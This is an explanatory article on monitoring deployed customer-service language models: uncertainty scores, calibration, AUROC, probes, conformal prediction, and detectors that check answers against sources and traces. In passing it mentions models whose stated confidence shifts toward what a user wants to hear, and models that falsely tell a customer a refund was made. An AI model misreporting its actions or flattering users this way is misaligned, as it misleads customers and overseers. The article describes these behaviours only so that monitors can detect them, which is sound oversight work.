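# Monitoring customer-service language models in production: detecting uncertain and anomalous answers and acting on them

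## How a customer-service language model works and what monitoring looks for

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, estimating at each step which piece is likely to come next. Its estimates come from training on a very large body of writing. Many companies now let such models answer customers with no employee reading the answer first. The term "support model" refers to the language model together with its instructions, the company documents it can read and the tools it can use.

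Most of the answers are fine, but a small share are badly wrong. The model writes both in the same fluent, polite style, so nobody can pick out the bad ones by tone. Monitoring means measuring the system after release to find them. Companies also test before release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain that this isn't enough because the tests mostly run in controlled conditions, which miss much of what real customers do, and because a model can respond differently to the same input at different times.

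### One refund request, step by step

A customer might write that her kettle arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. Usable rules for her case come from τ²-bench, a public test in which AI models serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) prints the shop's whole policy, which reads much like a real retailer's.

The model receives her message along with its standing instructions and the conversation so far. The policy requires the model to first confirm her identity by email address, or by name and zip code, even if she gives her user ID without being asked.

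Next, in a step called retrieval, software fetches company documents and adds them to the model's input. The model needs them because its training may not have included the shop's return rules, or the rules may have changed since. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, described a customer-service system in live use that runs three searches for each question, one by keyword and two by similarity of meaning. It merges the results into a list of 50 help articles, which a separate ranking model then reorders. In an early diagnosis on 309 past questions, the right article was among the 50 about 97% of the time, but at the top after reordering only 56% of the time. The language model read the top 20 and picked the right article in 81% of cases, so it corrected many of the ranking errors. It could not pick an article that was missing from its list, and such errors happen before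 the model starts writing.

Once the model has the documents, it can answer, ask a question or hand off the case. The kettle customer hasn't mentioned an order number, so the model asks for one.

Next the model needs to make a tool call, a structured request written for the company's software instead of the customer, such as looking up an order or changing an address. The benchmark's policy requires the model to check first that the order's status is "delivered." The customer must confirm the order number and the items, and choose whether the refund goes to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The model then lists all this back to her and waits for an explicit yes before making the call, which changes the order's status to "return requested" and triggers an email with instructions for sending the kettle back. From this point a mistake costs money, and the company's software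 may not catch it. Under the benchmark's airline policy, for example, the model has to check the cancellation rules itself because the booking system does not.

The last possibility is a handoff, in which a human employee takes over the conversation from the support model. The benchmark's policy allows this only when the model cannot handle the request with its own actions. In Wu and colleagues' system, the language model can propose a handoff, but ordinary program code, which tracks earlier clarifying questions and requests for a human, makes the decision.

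The system saves all of the above in a trace, the record of one conversation, including the retrieved documents, the tool calls and the model versions used.

### Uncertain, unusual and wrong

An uncertainty score is a number meant to rise with the chance that an answer or action is wrong. An anomaly is a conversation, or a trend across many conversations, that departs from what is normal for the system. High uncertainty, anomalies and errors overlap, but each can occur without the others.

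A model can be uncertain about an everyday question and still answer it correctly. For example, a customer might ask whether she can return a kettle she has used once. Two help articles are relevant, one about faulty goods and one about hygiene, and the model may be uncertain which applies but still give the right answer.

A hotel manager writes in Icelandic to return 140 kettles from a single order. The request is an anomaly, since the shop might see one like it once a year. But the same rules apply to 140 kettles as to one, and the model applies them correctly with a low uncertainty score.

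A customer asks how long he has to return an item. The system retrieves last year's page, which gives 60 days, but the limit is now 30. The model answers "60 days" with a low uncertainty score, and the conversation looks ordinary. This is a confident error, and neither an uncertainty score nor a search for unusual conversations will find it. It is probably also a silent failure, one that produces no alert anyone can act on.

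The clearest evidence that a model's uncertainty differs from the unfamiliarity of its input comes from image recognition. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the common practice of using uncertainty to spot unfamiliar inputs. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an airplane with great confidence, because it had no reason to learn what distinguishes both animals from airplanes. An ordinary but ambiguous picture can leave the same network undecided. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrate this with a network trained on handwritten digits and then shown pictures of clothing. Some of the digits scored high uncertainty and some of the clothes scored low. These networks choose from a short fixed list of labels, whereas a support model can write anything, so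 the size of the effect may not carry over. The distinction should still apply, because for any model, knowing which answer is right is different from knowing whether it has seen similar inputs before.

### Missing information and missing knowledge

A model can be uncertain because the customer left out a detail or because it doesn't know the answer. When the kettle customer leaves out her order number, the model cannot know which order she means. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, call this underspecification and stress that developers cannot train it away, because it arises during the conversation from what the user omits. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a well-known set of Google queries were ambiguous. The model can resolve this kind of uncertainty by asking the customer or looking up the missing detail. If the model is unsure whether the warranty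 covers limescale, the customer can't help, and it needs a better document, more training or a human who knows.

A little arithmetic separates the two. Following the formula in Kirchhof and colleagues, the probability of an action is a sum over the tasks the customer might have in mind:

P(action | message) = Σ P(action | task) × P(task | message)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the customer wants to return a kettle she already has and a 40% chance that she wants to cancel one still on its way. Suppose the model starts a return 95% of the time when a return is right and 5% of the time when a cancellation is. The probability that it starts a return is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, which looks like serious doubt. When asked, she replies that the kettle is on her kitchen table, and the probability rises to 0.95. Her answer removes the doubt about her request. The remaining 5% comes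 from the model's own uncertainty about what to do, which asking her again won't reduce.

Statisticians traditionally divide uncertainty into aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible). Kirchhof and colleagues argue that this division blurs once a chatbot can ask questions. If a customer leaves out an order number, for example, the uncertainty is irreducible when the message arrives, but the chatbot can remove it by asking for the number. For a support desk, it seems more useful to ask who has the missing information, since that determines what to do next.

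A single confidence score doesn't show why a model is uncertain. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to "find me a shirt," which may report low confidence because there are many similar shirts or because nobody mentioned a size. Matsnev had the model report two scores, one for how incomplete the request is and one for its confidence in the action, and made it ask a question whenever the incompleteness score reached 0.5.

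### Judging a score

In an invented example, a retailer's support model handles 100,000 conversations a week, and 500 of them contain a serious error, such as a refund that breaks the rules or a false statement about a customer's rights. The base rate, which is the share of all conversations that contain the failure being sought, is therefore 0.5%. In real systems, milder errors are much more common. Reviewers checked a sample of live sessions from the system that Wu and colleagues run, and 89.52% passed, so about one in ten failed.

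Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the retailer's model attaches 90% confidence to 100 answers, 90 of them should be correct. If only 70 are, the model is overconfident. A standard measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. If the model also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 are correct, the error across all 200 answers is half of 0.20 plus half of zero, or 0.10. Matsnev measured errors between 0.24 and 0.66 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on five benchmarks of simulated shopping, household and website tasks, and the model was overconfident on all of them.

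Good calibration isn't enough. A model that reported 99.5% confidence in every conversation would be perfectly calibrated at this retailer but useless for finding the 500.

The retailer also needs a score that ranks failures above successes, and AUROC measures how well a score does this. It is the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random success, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Suppose two failed conversations have uncertainty scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three successful ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 and 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

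Actual figures can be much worse. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested three simple uncertainty scores on the same simulated shop whose refund policy appears above. The AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and between 0.46 and 0.53 for Kimi-K2.5. These results are barely distinguishable from random guessing, which would score 0.5, though both models are now well behind the best.

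To turn a ranking into an alarm, somebody picks a threshold and flags everything above it. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that are flagged. If the retailer flags 10 conversations, 4 of them contain errors, and there were 8 errors to find, then precision is 40% and recall is 50%. The same measures apply to any yes-or-no decision, such as whether to ask a customer for clarification. In one of Matsnev's shopping tests, half the requests deliberately lacked details, and the model had to notice. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification with a precision of 27% and a recall of about 11%, compared with 69% and 83% for GLM-4.7. Asking at random would have given a precision of about 50%, so GPT-5.1's precision was worse than chance, though the test had only about 100 tasks.

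Precision depends heavily on the base rate of errors, while AUROC is not affected by it. If only 0.5% of answers are wrong, false alarms can easily outnumber real errors even when the score is good.

### The loop and its two speeds

Scores and alarms are only the start of a longer process, which runs in this order:

1. Score. Software attaches an uncertainty score to each answer or planned tool call.
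2. Detect. Further checks look for anomalies and broken rules. One common tool is a judge model, a language model that grades another model's conversations against written criteria.
3. Act. The system sends the answer, asks a question, holds back the tool call or makes a handoff.
4. Log. The system stores the trace.
5. Triage. Staff, usually with software to help, sort flagged conversations by severity and cause, and decide who or what deals with each.
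6. Repair. Someone corrects a help article, a rule, the instructions or the retrieval. Or they resort to fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on selected examples and changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output.
7. Check. The changed system must pass a release gate, a set of tests, before it serves customers.

Everything up to the log happens within seconds, while the customer waits. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at T-Tech that operates in this stage. The system carries out steps in the software that support staff use when its confidence is high, and passes them to a human operator when it isn't. It automated 45% of sessions this way.

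Triage, repair and checking take days or weeks. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb collected feedback from human support agents during their daily work with an AI assistant, which cut the time between retrainings from months to weeks.

The slow half is slow mainly because it takes time to learn whether an answer was right. During the conversation, only a score is available. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that correct labels for live cases are often delayed, expensive or impossible to get. The man with the wrong return deadline may not discover the error until day 45, when the shop refuses his parcel. There is also an argument for keeping the halves separate. In the system of Wu and colleagues, live traces never directly rewrite the rules, instructions or help articles. They go into review queues and into sets of old conversations that can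 be replayed through a changed version, so that people can audit each change and undo it.

It is unsettled how often the slow half of monitoring should run, and NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Rao and colleagues, lists how often to monitor among its open questions. The link between the two halves is also weak. A participant in one of NIST's workshops complained that the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear.

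The fast half does nothing about the 60-day answer, because no score is high and no pattern is odd. The error is discovered only if a reviewer happens to read that conversation or the customer complains. Fixing it means deleting last year's page, then replaying some old questions about returns to check whether the answers now give 30 days.

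## Estimating how uncertain the model is

The monitoring loop begins with an uncertainty score for each answer or planned tool call. Software can compute this score from the probabilities the model assigns while writing, the agreement between several answers to the same question, the confidence the model reports when asked, or the model's internal activity. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can use these scores to produce a short list of possible answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate.

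The choice of method depends largely on how much of the model's output and internal computation the company can see. If it rents its model over the internet, it often gets little besides the text. If it runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own machines, it can read everything the model computes. Price matters too, because a shop with 100,000 conversations a week pays for every extra call to the model.

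All these scores describe the model's own state or behavior, not whether its answer matches the shop's current rules. A model that gives last year's return deadline with high confidence can therefore score well on all of them.

### Token probabilities

The pieces in which a language model writes are called tokens, and they are words or parts of words. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one. The simplest uncertainty score averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the chosen tokens:

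score = −(1/L) × Σ ln p(token)

where L is the number of tokens. Suppose the model answers "You have 30 days," each word counts as one token, and the probabilities are 0.98, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.99. The negative logarithms are about 0.02, 0.05, 0.51 and 0.01, which average 0.15. Complete certainty about every word would give a score of zero.

A related score, token entropy, also uses the probabilities of the tokens that the software didn't pick. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread across several.

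Both scores take almost no extra computation, since the model computes the probabilities anyway. But the company that hosts the model has to provide those probabilities, and Oh and colleagues note that they aren't consistently available for most leading commercial models.

Averaging can hide doubt about a single important token. In the example, nearly all the doubt is about the number 30. If the model adds 36 polite words to the same four, each with a probability of 0.99, the average drops from 0.15 to 0.02, although the deadline is as doubtful as before. Adding up the logarithms instead of averaging them avoids this but makes every long answer look uncertain. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that length can also distort tests of a score. If wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, a score that only measures length will seem to detect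 errors.

The score can also be misleading because the same answer can be worded in many ways. For example, "You can't return opened headphones" and "We don't take back headphones once you've opened them" state the same rule. A model that is sure of the rule but could phrase it in twenty ways will give each phrasing a low probability, so the score will wrongly indicate that the model is unsure of the rule.

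How well token probabilities work seems to depend on the task. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 scores on trivia, school mathematics and programming. For Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, the length-averaged score had an AUROC of 0.71 on trivia and 0.64 on programming but only 0.39 on mathematics. On the mathematics problems, the model was on average more certain of its wrong answers than of its right ones. The mathematics figure is shaky because the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning and got nearly every problem wrong, leaving few right answers to compare. Still, a score that works well on factual questions may not work well on refund calculations.

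### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, sampling tokens with some randomness, and check whether the answers agree. Disagreement suggests that the model is guessing, because a model that has learned the rule should keep giving the same answer.

Semantic entropy measures this agreement by meaning, which deals with the wording problem. Software first sorts the answers into groups. Usually a second, smaller model takes two answers at a time and judges whether each implies the other, and if so they go into the same group. The score then depends only on the sizes of the groups:

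H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the answers that fall in group k.

Suppose a customer asks whether he can return headphones he has opened, and the software collects ten answers. Six mean that he can't, three mean that he can within 30 days, and one means that he can but only for store credit. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

H = 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90

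The score is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if each had a different meaning. Dividing the headphones question's score by that maximum gives 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The entropy score depends on how the answers are grouped. "You can return them within 30 days" implies "You can return them," but the reverse doesn't hold, so a strict grouping model would put the two in separate groups and raise the entropy. Separating them is right if the deadline matters to the customer.

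In this form, semantic entropy needs only the model's text, so it works with a rented model. (Some versions also weight the groups by token probabilities.) It is expensive, though, because ten samples require generating ten times as much text and comparing up to 45 pairs of answers in both directions. Companies can save money by taking fewer samples, but this makes the score coarser. With five samples, it has only seven possible values, one for each combination of group sizes. Fewer samples also miss more uncertainty. If the model would give a different answer one time in ten, five samples will all agree 59% of the time.

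The published results are mixed. In the comparison by Ou and colleagues, the two scores that ranked best overall both measure agreement by how similar the sampled answers are to one another. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 on trivia and 0.46 on mathematics for Qwen3-1.7B. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports that semantic entropy on a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, had an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia and 0.71 on long answers, where a single reply can contain dozens of separate facts.

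*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on 600 answers from four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. Cherif reversed the score after seeing this, which brought its AUROC to 0.527, so the original would have been 0.473. Cherif's explanation is that these small models tended to repeat the same popular misconception when they were wrong, while their correct answers varied more. One of the three question sets consists of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, which probably strengthened the effect. Support models are usually much larger, but their wrong answers can also agree with each other, because all ten samples normally draw on the same retrieved documents, which may be out of date.

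### Agreement and tool calls

Agreement is harder to measure for tool calls than for text, because software has to compare the effects of actions rather than the meanings of answers. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries may return the same result, and that the same call may return different results if something has changed in between. A support model might look up a customer by email in six samples and by name and zip code in four. Counting these as different actions gives an entropy of 0.67 nats, although both are correct under the shop's policy. The standard models for comparing sentences can't detect that the actions are interchangeable, so someone would have to write rules for each tool.

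Repeating a whole conversation is usually impossible, because the first run may already have refunded the money and the customer won't repeat her side of it. But the software can sample a planned tool call several times without executing it. For a refund, it could check whether the order number, items and payment method are the same each time.

Tool errors can also be hard to detect afterward. Lin and colleagues note that a call with a plausible but wrong argument can still return a valid-looking result, which the model then treats as correct. For example, an order number with two digits swapped may bring up another customer's order. Lin and colleagues also describe a 2026 training method by Zhou and colleagues that penalizes confident mistakes, so that the model's confidence in a step more closely matches whether the tool call succeeds.

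### Confidence stated in words

The cheapest way to estimate a rented model's uncertainty is to ask the model. Oh and colleagues used a short instruction telling the model to give only the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that its current response or action was correct. This adds one line of output and works with any model that can follow instructions. A variant is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True," which again requires access to token probabilities.

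It isn't clear what a model's stated confidence represents. The model generates the number like the rest of its text, and nothing forces it to reflect the computation that led to the answer. Lin and colleagues review studies finding that models favor high, round numbers, that training on human preferences may reinforce this, and that stated confidence can shift with what the user seems to want to hear. The last finding is a concern in customer service, where the user may be insisting on a refund.

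Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct if the company has cases with known outcomes. If answers marked "95%" are right 80% of the time, software can replace 95 with 80 and adjust every other confidence level in the same way. This correction, called recalibration, changes the numbers but normally keeps the answers in the same order, so it cannot help a score that fails to separate good answers from bad ones. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues varied the number of labeled runs used for fitting. As few as 25 improved calibration in about three quarters of the trials, but more labels did not improve the ranking.

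In Cherif's test, the best method was a form of self-rating in which the model scored each claim in its answer from 1 to 10. Its AUROC over all 600 answers was 0.688, against 0.638 for a simpler measure of agreement among five samples. These figures probably overstate how well both methods work. The model got 93% of the misconception questions wrong and 2.5% of a set of school science questions, so a method could do well just by separating the two sets. On questions people had typed into Google, the closest of the three sets to what customers ask, the AUROC fell to about 0.56 for self-rating and stayed at 0.64 for agreement.

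Cherif's figures also show that a method can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Self-rating ranked answers best but had a calibration error of 0.39. Semantic entropy, after the reversal, had the lowest calibration error of the six methods, 0.083, but ranked answers barely better than chance.

Ou and colleagues found that scores based on the model's own judgment worked better for the larger model in each family they tested. They conjecture that this depends on how well a model can reflect on its output. The open models they tested had at most 4 billion parameters, so one could reasonably expect the best current models to do better. But a stronger model can also be less well calibrated, as an experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro below illustrates.

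### Probes on the model's internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers and estimates whether the model is making something up. In its simplest form it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations for one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In other words, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds everything up and converts the total into a probability.

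A probe needs far less computation than the model itself, so it can score every token as the model writes it. Most of the work comes earlier, in fitting w and b to examples with known errors. Obeso and colleagues had models write long factual answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, mark each name, date and citation as supported or unsupported. They trained the probes for their two main models on about 25,000 samples. The labels were imperfect. A human checker agreed with them in 84% of 50 cases.

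On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a more elaborate version, which also trains small additions to the model's weights, reached 0.90. Semantic entropy reached only 0.71 on the same answers. The gap was wider on medical questions that were not in the probes' training data, where the simple probe reached 0.87, the elaborate version 0.91, and semantic entropy 0.60. The elaborate version can change how the model writes, but the researchers found that a penalty during training kept the change very small.

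Even so, the researchers judge the probes too unreliable for production. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of genuine names and dates, the best probes catch about 70% of invented ones. If the flags were independent, an answer with ten genuine names and dates would have a 65% chance of at least one false flag. The researchers also tried stopping the model whenever a token scored too high and having it output "I don't know" instead. To reduce made-up answers meaningfully, they had to lose about half of the correct ones.

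These probes look for invented entities, such as a court case that never happened, so they may miss some customer-service errors. "The warranty covers limescale" contains no invented entity, because the warranty and the limescale both exist and only the connection between them is wrong. The probes' training also did not cover answers that contradict a document the model has been given, which is a central concern for a system that answers from help articles. The probes sometimes work outside their training, as they did on mathematics problems, but a company would be wise to train them on its own labeled conversations. These should include long answers, because probes trained only on short ones scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC on long text.

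Probes require access to a model's activations, which companies that rent a model don't have. These companies may be able to run each answer through a smaller open model and probe that model's activations instead, which requires an extra pass over the text. A probe attached to one model did nearly as well on text written by another, usually within 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. It is unknown whether any of this also works for actions. Among the 120 papers they surveyed, Lin and colleagues found no study testing whether a probe trained on factual questions can predict mistakes in long tasks with tools.

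### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a number. A company chooses an acceptable miss rate, say 10%, and the method produces sets that contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. It can use almost any of the scores above. The guarantee still holds with a poor score, but the sets are larger and so less useful.

Sorting requests by type is a good use for it. Suppose a classifier assigns each incoming message a probability of being a return, a cancellation, an exchange or a warranty claim. The company takes 99 past messages that staff have labeled correctly and proceeds as follows:

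1. For each message, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct type. A high value means that the classifier did badly.
2. Sort the 99 values from low to high and take the 90th, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new message, keep every type whose value is at most 0.85, which means every type with a probability of at least 0.15.

If a message gets 0.62 for a return, 0.25 for a cancellation, 0.08 for an exchange and 0.05 for a warranty claim, the set is {return, cancellation}, and the support model can ask the customer which she means. If another message gets 0.93 for a return, the set is {return}, and the model can go ahead.

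The guarantee relies on the new message and the 99 old ones being exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information. A product recall would break this assumption overnight by filling the inbox with messages unlike the old ones, and so would a new rule that changes which type is correct. Lin and colleagues list extensions that correct for a known shift in the inputs or adjust the miss rate as results come in. The standard method still doesn't cover a conversation in which each step depends on the ones before.

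Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all messages. If 5% of messages are warranty claims, the sets could leave out "warranty" for every one of them and the overall rate could still be 90%. A company that cares about warranty claims would need to calibrate on them separately. Stricter guarantees also require more data. With 99 labeled messages, a miss rate of 1% means using the largest of the 99 values, so one badly misjudged message can let almost every type into the set.

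The method works much less well for free text than for request types. There are only a few request types, staff can label them quickly, and if the set contains two, the system can ask the customer which one they meant. A question about opened headphones has countless possible replies, and a set of three that contradict each other is useless to the customer. Researchers have worked around this by restricting what the model may answer, by calibrating when to stop drawing samples, or by deleting unsupported claims from a long answer until the rest meets the target. Deleting claims seems the most promising for customer support, but someone still has to judge many past claims one by one, and an answer about a refund may not make sense with a sentence missing.

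### Results on simulated customer service

Most of the tests so far involve single questions, but Oh and colleagues also applied the three scores that need the least computation to whole conversations. The near-random retail results mentioned earlier, from the simulated shop, are part of this test. It also covered the telecom part of τ²-bench, where customers' phones have lost service, mobile data or picture messaging. Each part has 114 tasks, which each model attempted once while another language model played the customer. The researchers averaged each score over the whole conversation. The last three columns of the table give the AUROC for how well these averages separated failed tasks from successful ones.

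| Model and tasks | Tasks completed | Token likelihood | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

The best result, 0.685, means that GPT-4.1's stated confidence was higher for a successful telecom conversation than for a failed one about two times out of three. Telecom with GPT-4.1 was also the only case where the link between scores and outcomes was clearly stronger than chance. Kimi-K2.5's telecom figures look similar but are weak evidence, because it failed only about 4 of the 114 tasks. No single score was best in every case.

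The researchers offer three explanations. Long, free-form conversations make averaged token probabilities less informative, much as the polite words did in the return deadline example. The model's stated confidence becomes inflated as the conversation grows and fills with irrelevant details. Some steps also have several right answers, so a model may be uncertain whether to ask for an email address or look up an order first, even though either would be correct.

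The paper mainly argues that a measure of uncertainty should account for what happens between turns. A support model can reduce its uncertainty by asking the customer or checking the database, whereas one that only reasons to itself may become more confident without learning anything. A plain average of uncertainty treats both alike. In the telecom tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply toward the end of failed conversations than of successful ones. The paper sketches an alternative in which a well-founded question or lookup lowers the running total by the amount of information it brings in, and other actions raise it. To use this, software would have to judge which actions are well founded and estimate how much each reply reveals, both of which are hard problems.

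The scores also leave out how unpredictable the customer's replies are, which in principle is part of a conversation's uncertainty. Estimates of this unpredictability from the support model's own token probabilities differed markedly from those of the model that played the customer. It would presumably be even harder to estimate for real customers.

### Why confidence in each step doesn't add up

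Even if a company solved these problems and had a perfectly calibrated score for every step, it wouldn't know how likely the whole conversation was to succeed. Multiplying the probabilities works only if errors at different steps are independent.

Lin and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent takes two steps, and the success of both depends on one toss of a fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 50% in each is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But the true chance that both steps succeed is 50% if both succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

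Longer conversations leave more room for error, but how much more depends on how the errors are spread across conversations, which the confidence in each step doesn't show. If each conversation has ten steps, each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 60% of conversations (0.95¹⁰) have no error. If the errors all fall in the same conversations, perhaps because the model misread what the customer wanted and got everything after that wrong, 95% have no error. If no conversation has more than one error, only 50% have none.

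Dependence like this occurs in practice. In a simulated household game, Lin and colleagues used a planning program to check whether each action took the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would complete them without such a mistake, but 62% did. For 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

Multiplying the steps' confidence scores also assumes that a mistake can't be corrected. If the model looks up the wrong order and the customer notices, the conversation can still end well. Overconfidence in the individual steps also accumulates. In a separate experiment with chains of four arithmetic problems, this caused about ten times as much error in the estimate as dependence between the steps.

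### Testing stated confidence against the step number

A company could instead have the model state, at each step, the probability that the whole task will succeed. Lin and colleagues compared this with a deliberately crude formula that estimates the chance of success only from the number of steps taken so far. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

| Model and task | Stated confidence | Step number only |
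|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, research questions | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, research questions | Higher than the step number | 0.495 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household game | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household game | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The research questions required the model to look up and combine facts from several articles in at most six steps. Most runs took about three, so the step number carried little information. Qwen2.5-32B had a small advantage over the step number, but it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro's advantage remained significant, but its probabilities were much less accurate than those of the crude formula. Gemini also answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B, but its calibration error was higher (0.25 versus 0.13).

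In the household game, which allowed 50 steps, the step number was easily the best predictor of success. Successful runs tended to finish early, while failing ones continued toward the limit. Runs in which Llama-3.1-8B stated higher confidence were more likely to fail. Reversing its ratings would give a score of only 0.707, still below that of the crude formula. Recalibration reduced its calibration error to almost zero, but only by assigning nearly every step the same 11% chance of success.

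These are not customer-service tasks, and the household results come from small models. Any company can still run the same test on its own records, since turns are easy to count. If a computationally heavy uncertainty score can't identify failed conversations better than the turn count does, there is little reason to use it. The comparison must use the number of turns so far, because a live system doesn't know how long the conversation will be. In the research-question experiment, adding the final length, which a live monitor wouldn't have, raised the crude formula's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645.

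In all four runs, the models were overconfident late in the task, regardless of how confident they were at the start. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, underestimated its chances by 12 percentage points on average over the first ten steps of the household game and overestimated them by 42 points over the last ten. A single calibration figure for the whole run partly hides this late overconfidence, so it makes sense to measure early and late turns separately.

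The first mistake usually came well before that, about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. At that step, both models' average confidence in the action was about 85%. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but it had used so many steps that no more than one run in ten succeeded.

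## Detecting bad or unusual conversations by other means

A confident error has a low uncertainty score by definition, so a company also needs detectors that don't depend on that score. These use evidence such as the tool calls in the trace, the help articles the model read, the customer's reaction, or the difference between this week's conversations and last month's. Most of them run after the conversation ends, when a slow check doesn't keep the customer waiting.

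### Fixed rules

The simplest detector is a rule written in ordinary code, such as one that flags any refund above $200 or any return the model starts for an order whose status isn't "delivered." Such rules cost little to run and give the same result every time, and staff can see at once why a rule flagged something. Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring software, recommends code for plain yes-or-no conditions, such as a word that must never appear or a citation every response must contain.

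A monitor can also catch false statements by comparing what the model told the customer with what it did. If the model writes "I've refunded your kettle" and the trace contains no successful refund call, the statement is false. Recognizing the claim may take a language model, since there are many ways to word it, but ordinary code can look for the refund call.

Rules catch only problems that somebody anticipated. A $200 refund limit won't stop a $40 refund to someone who isn't entitled to one. A ban on the word "guaranteed" would stop some reckless promises but also flag ordinary statements such as "your kettle is guaranteed for two years."

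### Checking an answer against its sources

Software can also check whether the retrieved documents support what the model wrote. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes one method, using the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. The method splits the answer into separate claims and compares each one with short, overlapping pieces of the retrieved text, because a single pass over a long text can miss a subtle contradiction. It then checks each claim against the whole text, using the first result as a guide, because the piece-by-piece check can miss evidence elsewhere in the text.

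*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) defines grounding as whether the evidence given to the system supports a statement, regardless of whether the statement is true. The answer "60 days," taken from last year's returns page, would therefore pass a grounding check even if the policy has since changed.

The reverse also happens, because a helpful reply contains many sentences that no document supports. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on complaints. Its detector looks for hallucinations, which are statements that a model makes up. It retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot did, summarizes the conversation so far and has a language model list every unsupported statement. A second prompt rates each statement's severity from 1 to 5 and drops those below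 4. In one conversation about consumer courts, the first step listed two phone numbers and the closing offer "feel free to ask." The second step kept the phone numbers, which it rated 5, and dropped the offer, which it rated 1.

The researchers tested it on 115 conversations between legal experts and the chatbot, which ran on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They compared it with two detectors designed for single questions.

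| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 31% | 97% |
| HHEM 2.1 | 28% | 98% |
| HalluDetect, using Llama 3.1 | 55% | 81% |
| HalluDetect, using GPT-4o mini | 54% | 94% |

Even the better detector was wrong in nearly half its flags, although the conversations contained about four hallucinations each. Its precision would be lower in a system with fewer errors. The recall figures may also be too high, because the annotators worked with HalluDetect's output, and people easily overlook errors that a tool hasn't flagged.

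The check's errors included flagging an email address that the user had supplied earlier in the chat and missing a plausible but wrong street address for an airline office. The check is also slow. It processed about 2.5 times as much text as the chatbot, which the researchers estimate would take about 23 minutes per conversation on a small model.

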